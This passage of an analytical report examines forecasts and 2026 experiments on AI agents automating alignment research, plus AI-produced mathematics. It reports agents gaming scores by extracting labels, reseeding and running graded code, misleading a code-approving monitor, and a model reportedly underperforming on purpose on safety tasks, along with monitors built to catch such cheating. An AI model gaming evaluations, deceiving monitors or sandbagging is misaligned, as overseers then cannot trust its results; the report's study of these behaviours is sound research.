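Africa also guessed that work in mathematics and theory would lag 6 to 12 months behind experiments on AI models, partly because of benchmark scores. Such scores go out of date quickly. In March 2026 the best model he knew of solved 37.5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from about 10% a few months earlier. His other reason, which doesn't depend on scores, is a colleague's view that people find it hard to verify whether a theorist has simplified a real problem in the right way. Benchmarks made up of already formulated problems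 don't test that kind of simplification.

### Forecasts of faster AI research

Forecasters have produced more precise numbers than the interviewees, but for different quantities. The AI Futures Project, which regularly forecasts AI progress, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In August 2026 the project's Daniel Kokotajlo estimated it at 2. He assumed that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would mark Automated Coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

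The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting value, and Kokotajlo had a wide range to choose from. Starting at 4, the average in an internal survey of Anthropic employees, would give September 2027. Starting at 1.04, the lowest figure from a METR trial and roughly his lower bound, would give April 2030. These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible.

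Even an Automated Coder might not speed up research much on its own. In the invented interpretability project, writing code took 20 days of thinking out of 100. Speeding up that part alone twentyfold would shorten the project to 81 days, making it about 1.2 times as fast. A fast humanlike researcher would also speed up the reading, the analysis and the choice of experiments. Early signs suggest that AI may gain some of the judgement this work requires. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 on a par with human experts in choosing promising research, at least on tasks with verifiable answers.

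In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa models how AI research as a whole might speed up. He assumes that AI does a share f of the tasks instantly and that people divide the rest among themselves. This multiplies research labour by 1/(1 − f), the same rule as the ceiling in the speed-up formula. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which multiplies research labour by 1.33 to 2. In his median forecast, f passes 99% in 2032, and in most of his simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

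Most of that growth comes from more human researchers and, above all, more chips, which Kwa assumes will increase 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Automation contributes less because he raises labour to a power α before multiplying it by the contribution of compute, and his assumptions put α between about 0.1 and 0.35. If automation multiplied labour by 100 while compute stayed the same, research output would rise only 1.6 to 5 times. Kwa calls his parameters "basically educated guesses" and says the project took him about 15 hours.

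*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens after AI can do all AI research. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost the same to run as today's systems, OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers. They say the number could be ten times higher or lower.

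That estimate requires converting tokens into human work, as did the calculation in Finnveden's *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*. His made-up rate comes to 2.9 million tokens for an eight-hour day. Chan and colleagues use 500,000 tokens a day, the average that AI models wrote in benchmark runs of up to eight hours. This measured rate is better than a guess, but it doesn't show whether the models did a day's worth of expert research.

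Their forecast of the acceleration starts from this formula:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means a larger or more able workforce, so E grows in proportion to A. The pace of progress is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Based on earlier estimates for three areas of AI research, the paper sets λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, a difference of 0.39.

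1. Each time software quality doubles, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The first takes 4.5 months, the current rate for the efficiency of training.
4. After about 8.5 doublings the pace is ten times today's. The first nine doublings take about 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This figure is uncertain because progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, and for two of the three research areas the uncertainty range includes values at which it isn't. The estimates also come from years in which companies were adding compute quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. The calculation leaves out any shortage of compute and the time needed for training runs, which can be three months or more.

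Most of this acceleration comes from each generation of AI being better or cheaper than the last. A workforce of fast humanlike researchers has a fixed level of ability, so only the exponent on labour applies to it directly. In Forethought's scenario, with 900 times as much thinking, research would initially go about 2 to 11 times faster using METR's range for α, and almost 14,000 times faster using Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40.

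No interviewee suggested anything like 14,000. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers have validated such formulas only on growth of a few percent a year, and that the formulas don't account for some problems having to be solved in order. Kwa's result fits the interviewees' range of 2 to 20 much better. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because he took his parameters from other forecasts and from asking people who may have had much the same intuitions as the interviewees.

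Nobody has estimated these exponents for alignment research. Labour would probably matter more there, particularly in theory, which has few experiments to wait for. Labour made up about four-fifths of the cost of the small alignment project with two chips. An exponent of 0.8 would turn 900 times as much thinking into about 230 times as much progress, but only if the work divided almost perfectly among the copies. A proof whose steps must be done in order would go at most 30 times faster, or about 90 times if the copies also worked through the night.

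## Experiments in which AI agents pursued a measurable alignment goal

Anthropic ran two experiments in 2026 that replace some of this guesswork with measurements. In each, AI agents spent days trying to improve a score on an alignment problem, and the researchers compared the agents' results with people's. Neither experiment varied how fast the agents thought, but the agents' timetables give some idea of how much of the work was thinking, which limits how much a fast humanlike researcher could shorten it.

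### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its supervisor. The weak model stands in for people who have to train AI systems more capable than themselves.

The teacher model in this experiment had about half a billion parameters and the student about four billion. Their task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher labeled a set of examples, getting some wrong, and the student trained on those labels without seeing the correct ones. A student trained this way may copy the teacher's mistakes, or it may use what it already knows to avoid them.

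Wen and colleagues scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 65% with the teacher's labels has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 1 would mean the student did as well with the teacher's labels as it would have with correct ones.

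Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, using about 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in tokens and training runs.

Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly, though according to Anthropic they still scored almost three times as high as the people had. This fits Trammell's concern that copies of one model tend to choose the same path, and it suggests that a few words of direction can help. The agents did worse when they were given a fixed sequence of steps. Without one, they ran quick, small experiments to check an assumption before committing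 to full training.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates the best method's performance. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they chose methods using the same data on which the methods were graded. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the two leading methods on tasks the agents had not optimised for, adjusting only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code, because it relied on the untrained student's guesses, which were poor for code.

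A trial on a production model was less successful. Wen and colleagues tested a method that estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, combines this estimate with the student's own guess, and trains on the corrected labels. It improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by half a point, which is within the noise. The model's guesses on production data were too weak to correct the labels, and the researchers suspect that their way of asking for them was too simple. Anthropic's announcement describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the method's PGR in the paper is 0.78. Neither document reports a production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

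The agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem, in four ways:

- They found shortcuts in the data. In the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so the teacher was unnecessary.
- They trained the same method with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.
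- They ran the computer code that the student was supposed to judge, and read off whether it worked.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the old ones. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used the tricks.

The comparison with people is rough, because the two researchers tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in a total of 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its later experiment, their time would cost $16,800, almost as much as the agents cost. So for similar money the agents got a much higher score in slightly less calendar time. Nobody knows how long two people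 would have needed to reach 0.97, so we can't calculate a speed-up from this experiment.

### Ten alignment failures

The August 2026 experiment, by Chen and colleagues, covered ten ways in which models misbehave. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the behaviour out of a small model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent repeated the same loop for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving:

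1. It read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searched the web, and ranked a few candidate methods.
2. It wrote a short paper describing its choice, along with the code.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or training on text written by a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
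5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result to a forum that the other agents could read.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these. For example, closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives an overall score of 40%. If the result on any benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero.

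The table lists the best valid score for each failure and the number of attempts. The last column is the average time per attempt if all five agents worked for the full 48 hours.

| Alignment failure | Share of the gap closed | Attempts | Minutes per attempt, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a goal's measure) | 96% | 44 | 327 |
| Deception | 82% | 163 | 88 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 151 | 95 |
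| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 152 | 95 |
| Social bias | 60% | 170 | 85 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 209 | 69 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 162 | 89 |
| Hallucination | 40% | 200 | 72 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 188 | 77 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 221 | 65 |

The attempts add up to 1,660, but the paper's text gives 1,601 methods, so some of the counts may be slightly high. The reward-hacking run probably ended early, since its score was already close to perfect.

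The methods mostly worked outside the setting in which the agents developed them. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

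This success depended on having several benchmarks to improve at once. In one run in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark. They closed 71% of the gap on it, but the same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and did worse than no training on a third. People had chosen and checked all the benchmarks before the 48 hours began.

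According to Chen and colleagues, the fixes also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The capability check rejected a fix only if the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points, because its samples were too small to show that smaller drops were real.

### The 28 human researchers

The 30 human ideas came from 28 people and covered seven of the failures. These people had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the failures. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

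Each person had up to eight hours per idea and never saw a result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Neglecting one benchmark is enough to produce a zero, and a researcher who saw that score could have tried to fix the problem the same afternoon, as the agents could. At about 90 minutes per attempt, five agents would have trained and scored roughly 20 models in the 6.4 hours. The agents' reported result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes the agents look better than they are.

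In Anthropic's announcement, the size of the agents' advantage over humans depends heavily on which methods are compared. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of six people's ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both methods had the same core mechanism, training the model to give the answer it would give without pressure. The agents' version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true.

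The comparison can't show whether the agents have better ideas than the experts, or how quickly the experts would have reached the same scores with their own chip and leaderboard. Chen and colleagues treat it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

The August agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a human proposal than in 30 where they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because within about 20 attempts they were exploring no more widely than the other agents. In the April experiment, by contrast, distinct starting points mattered. The August agents began with a literature survey and a list of benchmarks, which may already have pointed them towards good methods.

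### A checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model can align a slightly stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. To keep attempts quick, they let Sonnet 5 write training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

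Anthropic's announcement calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, a claim the paper does not make. The paper says that published pipelines for open models use 100 to 1,000 times more data, and warns that the result covers only the ten failures. Production training must handle many other behaviours, and the early version had already learned from some alignment data. The agent also optimised its solution against the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so that score may be inflated. Still, it got most of the way to the released model's score in two and a half days, which is the most direct evidence that agents can speed up part of a company's real alignment work.

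### Cheating, the new title and outside checks

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had AI models read all the agents' records, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

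The low rate partly reflects better defences. The August agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not extract the correct labels one by one. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and these agents mostly did not hide what they were doing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects agents' mistakes to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

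The paper's original title included the claim that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate" alignment failures. A later version narrows the title to "well-characterized" failures without giving a reason. The main results are the same, so the change probably doesn't correct an error. The most likely reason is that the original title was broader than the original abstract, which already limited its conclusion to well-characterized failures. Other edits also narrow the claims. The paper now describes general capability as "largely" preserved and the human proposals as "one-shot" methods, and a sentence that contrasted an objective benchmark with a fallible human now refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations".

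No outside team seems to have repeated either experiment by November 2026, although the code for both is public. The closest thing to an independent check is *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three other automated runs at the non-profit Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and the researchers found it hard to predict when they would. These are case studies of different problems, so they neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's numbers.

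### How much of the loop was thinking?

A 48-hour run with 30 minutes of training per attempt has room for at most 96 attempts in sequence, even if the agent thinks instantly. Scoring also takes time. Chen and colleagues chose benchmarks that could be scored in about 30 minutes, and if scoring took the full 30 minutes, only 48 attempts would fit. The agents working on sycophancy averaged 44 attempts each.

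The table above gives a rough range for how long the thinking took per attempt. On sycophancy, an attempt took at most 65 minutes, including about 30 for training and up to 30 for scoring. That leaves between 5 and 35 minutes for reading, choosing a method, writing code and getting approval. The same subtraction for jailbreaks, at 95 minutes per attempt, leaves 35 to 65 minutes. An infinitely fast thinker could have made 1.1 to 2.2 times as many attempts on sycophancy and 1.6 to 3.2 times as many on jailbreaks. If a run ended before the 48 hours were up, the gain would be lower.

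Each experiment takes longer when the agents train a larger model. Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another 12 on one with 72 billion, with eight chips for each agent. The first group submitted 341 trained models, or one per agent about every six hours, and the second submitted 227, or one about every nine hours. Each submission needed an audit of 548 conversations, and all the agents in a run shared six scoring programs. The sources give no figure for how much of this time the agents spent thinking, but training and waiting in queues probably account for much of the increase over the small models.

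In April, a single training run took up to two hours. The nine agents worked for about 89 hours each, enough for 44 two-hour runs in a row. An agent-hour cost $22 in April, including training, while Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent in August at about $4 an hour. The comparison is rough, but if the April agents cost about as much to run, most of the money went on chips for training models.

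More attempts might also add little. Across the August runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. On the 72-billion-parameter model, agents submitted the winning method 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions was better. When Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different places on the deception leaderboard, the winner did no better in Petri than a method from the middle. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or the small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. In either case, faster-thinking agents would only have reached the same plateau sooner.

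### Faster thought, parallel work or cheap attempts

Nobody has run the obvious test of giving the same agents a faster version of the same model and comparing their scores hour by hour, so separating the three possible sources of the gain requires other evidence.

Parallel work clearly saved calendar time in April. Nine agents put in 800 hours within five days, which would take one agent 33 days of working around the clock. It is less clear that the agents helped one another. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 23% to 17%, but the comparison used one run per condition, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than six percentage points.

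The agents probably outperformed people mostly because their attempts were cheap. At $150 an hour, an eight-hour human proposal costs up to $1,200. The same money would pay for 300 hours of an August agent, not counting the cost of chips. That is enough for about 200 attempts at 90 minutes each, more than the 163 in the whole deception run. The agents mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published work. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas may compensate for weaker research taste, the sense of which ideas will work.

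While developing the April system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the experiments. The agents then did much worse than when they developed ideas as they went. Many of the ideas written in advance sounded principled but failed in practice. These runs were preliminary, but they suggest that the agents learned more from each score than from further reasoning.

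Suppose that training and scoring take an hour in the August experiment, and that a researcher needs an hour's thought between attempts. A person would make four attempts in a working day, while a fast humanlike researcher at s = 30 would make about 46 in 48 hours. The person would need 16 calendar days to make 46 attempts, so the speed-up is about eight. Most of that comes from working through nights and weekends, because each attempt is only about twice as fast. If each attempt instead needed eight hours' thought, the time allowed for the human proposals, the fast researcher would complete 38 attempts in two days. A person who ran one attempt overnight each working day would need over seven weeks to do the same, so the speed-up would be about 27.

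Today's agents already make about 30 to 44 attempts in 48 hours, so on these tasks a fast humanlike researcher would gain little by trying more methods. Any larger gain would have to come from trying better ones. Starting from an expert's idea didn't help the agents, but nobody has tested using expert judgement between attempts.

That judgement could matter more for failures that take longer to observe. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and fear that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities. If one test took two days, a 48-hour run would allow a single attempt. They suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that only the most promising ones are given a long test. A researcher at s = 30 could also make such predictions, and would have 60 days' worth of thinking time during each two-day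 test.

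## Experiments in which AI agents did open-ended research or theory

Anthropic's agents could check a score to learn whether an experiment had worked. Most alignment research has no such score, so researchers have to decide what evidence would answer the question and notice when an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this.

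### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues found two teams that had submitted papers to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made them public. Each team wrote down a central question from its paper without hinting at promising approaches. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days to answer the question in a paper of its own, with $3,000 for model use and a budget for chips. It had full internet access but couldn't look up the answer because the human paper wasn't online. The original authors graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

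One question, from a team that included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models take on and how well developers can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it was built for.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained that the agents had used small or hand-picked datasets, and that the writing made it hard to tell what mattered. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, said the agent had made "a huge leap" by trying a few unsuccessful signals and concluding that no signal could work.

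The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas.

The agents went wrong when they began testing those hypotheses. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches on weak evidence within 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 110. Both had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each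 finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

A faster version of the same agent would have produced the same poor paper sooner. Kirgis and colleagues also doubt that more time would have helped. Extended reasoning did help somewhat, since the literature reviews and the writing were much worse in pilot runs without it.

A fast humanlike researcher would probably have used the time differently. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. At s = 30, a researcher could do 210 hours of thinking in those seven hours, or more than five working weeks, and few good researchers would leave a rejected draft alone for that long. The full six days would allow about two working years of thinking. The personas agent's last experiment took nine hours on three chips, so such a researcher could run up to 16 experiments of that length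 in a row and think for almost seven working weeks during each. The human authors spent months on their papers and used far more chip time, so some of their experiments might not fit into six days, however fast the researcher thought.

To test whether the software around the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But its experiments were still too small, and it contributed nothing new.

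The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. The core team is also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they note in their own paper. The graders' objections are specific enough that these possible biases probably had little effect on the verdicts, but two questions are a small sample. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

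Seven of the eleven collaborators had expected the agents to cherry-pick their results, but the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative findings. In Anthropic's experiments, where agents were trying to raise a score, they sometimes cheated.

### What human direction added

*Aligning Autoresearch*, the October 2026 paper on "co-improvement" between people and agents, measured how much a person's direction contributes. Its agent, which ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, spent ten rounds building a benchmark for other research agents. Good benchmark problems are hard for those agents but still valid and useful, and there is no formula for writing them.

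The agent worked alone, with a one-sentence statement of what to test, or with a detailed specification and a list of sources that a person had chosen. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. The table gives the scores of two models that took no part in the revisions, so a lower score means a harder benchmark.

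| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 | 80 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 | 81 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed, with sources | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 | 75.4 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed, with sources | 84.4 | 52 |

Detailed direction roughly halved the weaker model's score on Rebuttal Bench. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 5, which still scored 84.4 on Graveyard Bench. The comparison with no direction is also loose, because it relies on a single run in which the agent picked its own subject. The detailed specification always came with the chosen sources, so the gain may come as much from those sources as from good judgement.

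A cleaner comparison came from an agent building a benchmark about bugs that quietly make a model's training worse. After five rounds the agent had stalled, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. The team then split the run in two and told the agent on one branch to set a task that takes several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by testing how the code behaves. Muse Spark ended at 64.2 on that branch and 88.1 on the other. The instructions were the sort of practical advice an experienced colleague gives after looking at the results, and they didn't change what the benchmark measured.

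Kirgis and colleagues' agents did little with general criticism, but this agent made good use of concrete instructions. A fast humanlike researcher could therefore benefit from such agents as assistants. It could read the results as soon as a round ended, write three instructions in a few seconds of calendar time, and leave the engineering to the agents.

Someone would still have to check that the assistants had done the work honestly. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a test of how well AI monitors detect cheating, called HackBench, which uses 169 records of agents' research runs. In 41 of them the agent cheated, and in the other 128 the team inserted a cheat. The median record is about a million characters long and contains 264 commands, one of which is part of the cheat. The monitor has to identify the commands that are part of the cheat. Its F1 score combines the share of flagged commands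 that were really cheats with the share of cheats that it found, and 100 is perfect. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88. Every record contains a cheat, so HackBench doesn't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

### Testing skill at safety research

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes a large public benchmark of AI safety research. AISafetyResearchBench is only a proposal so far, so it has no tasks and no model has a score on it. frmsaul suggests filling it with number-go-up tasks, such as making a small model resist jailbreaks or finding out what is wrong with a model that someone has deliberately altered. Some existing benchmarks cover parts of this. AuditBench, for example, evaluates techniques for auditing a model's alignment.

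frmsaul argues that a public ranking would show researchers which tasks they can delegate to which models, and would give AI companies a reason to compete on safety research. It might also expose a model that underperforms on purpose. According to the post, OpenAI recently disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had done this on safety research tasks. A low score could then mean either that a model lacks the skill or that it is holding back.

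Even a finished AISafetyResearchBench would provide little evidence about conceptual research. frmsaul expects people to keep building threat models, designing metrics and deciding which metrics are worth improving. Answers to some questions are also hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models.

Shadow evaluations could fill part of this gap. They need no metric, only an unpublished piece of work and authors willing to grade an agent's attempt at the same question. An evaluator could use them on threat models as well as experiments. The graders' own views would be a bigger problem for threat models, because an author who rejects a rival account has no data to support that judgment. Several graders from different schools of thought would help, but each would need days to review one attempt.

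### Open problems in mathematics

Formal theory is easier to test, and the closest evidence comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most significant and difficult. Each problem is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof that passes the check.

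GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Its two solutions took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247. Epoch AI then made further attempts with bigger budgets, which solved three more. Astra solved two of the five problems every time it tried, and the other three in four of ten attempts. Another 172 attempts on other problems all failed. Each success cost at most $1,384, but the whole effort cost over $220,000, nearly all of it on failed attempts.

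These results may understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that one of the company's unreleased models disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, in May. The written proof took 18 pages, according to Epoch AI, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

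On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 results from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says 63% of the results are full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. Each result took an average of about three hours of computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failures took as long, the model used about 32 hours of computing per published result.

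Some of the work is highly important. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. The result has a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI has also checked. The result did not come from the usual three-hour procedure, and according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a person edited the text to make it more readable.

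By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them through OpenAI's release. All 68 had been open in August. The count of 17 isn't comparable with the official score of two, because OpenAI's model worked without Epoch AI's limits.

### How the proofs have held up

About 42% of OpenAI's results came with complete Lean proofs. The rest need human readers to check them, and readers soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 repairs by 10 October, which they considered normal for new mathematics. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the number of withdrawals at three.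 It quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A correct proof can also be of little use to people at first. According to Infobae, one mathematician could not understand the model's paper on one of his favourite problems. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that a proof in the release simplifies a number theorist's own work, although he doesn't know whether anyone understands it. The same article makes the very large claim, also second-hand, that a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself in November and that researchers have since verified the proof.

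A Lean check shows that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the accompanying paper contains the same proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with its Lean version and found that the two do not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean version solves the problem but that the paper contains a different argument.

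The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is more serious because it is about whether the formal statement is the one people care about. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the theory exists mathematically, which is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues that the proof establishes only a weak sort of existence. Under the official description of the problem, that sort doesn't count unless the solver also proves further properties, such as a minimum mass for the theory's particles. Woit's objection would hold even if the Lean code had no errors.

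### From mathematics to alignment theory

Erdős's problems are unrelated to alignment, and the fields listed in OpenAI's reasoning summaries include number theory and statistical physics. The field closest to alignment is theoretical computer science. The main theorem in the 2018 paper on debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. OpenAI now claims to have disproved one of that field's best-known assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. AI systems that can do this should be able to tackle many precisely stated questions in alignment theory.

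Stating the questions precisely is the harder part. The formal version of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, so there is little room for dispute about its meaning. A theorem about honest AI systems would need a definition of an honest answer, which alignment theorists would have to write and defend themselves. The Yang–Mills dispute concerns an official problem description that physicists and mathematicians have had for decades, and alignment theory has no description that settled to check a theorem against.

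*Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) reports that agents deciding for themselves which parts of mathematics to formalise make different choices from human experts. Mathematicians quoted by Infobae doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions its model answered, and suspect that the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find precise questions that surprise specialists, at least in fields whose definitions already exist.

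Different choices of subject may be useful in mathematics, where a correct theorem on an odd topic does no harm, but they would be more of a problem in alignment theory, where a theorem matters because it is relevant to a particular danger.

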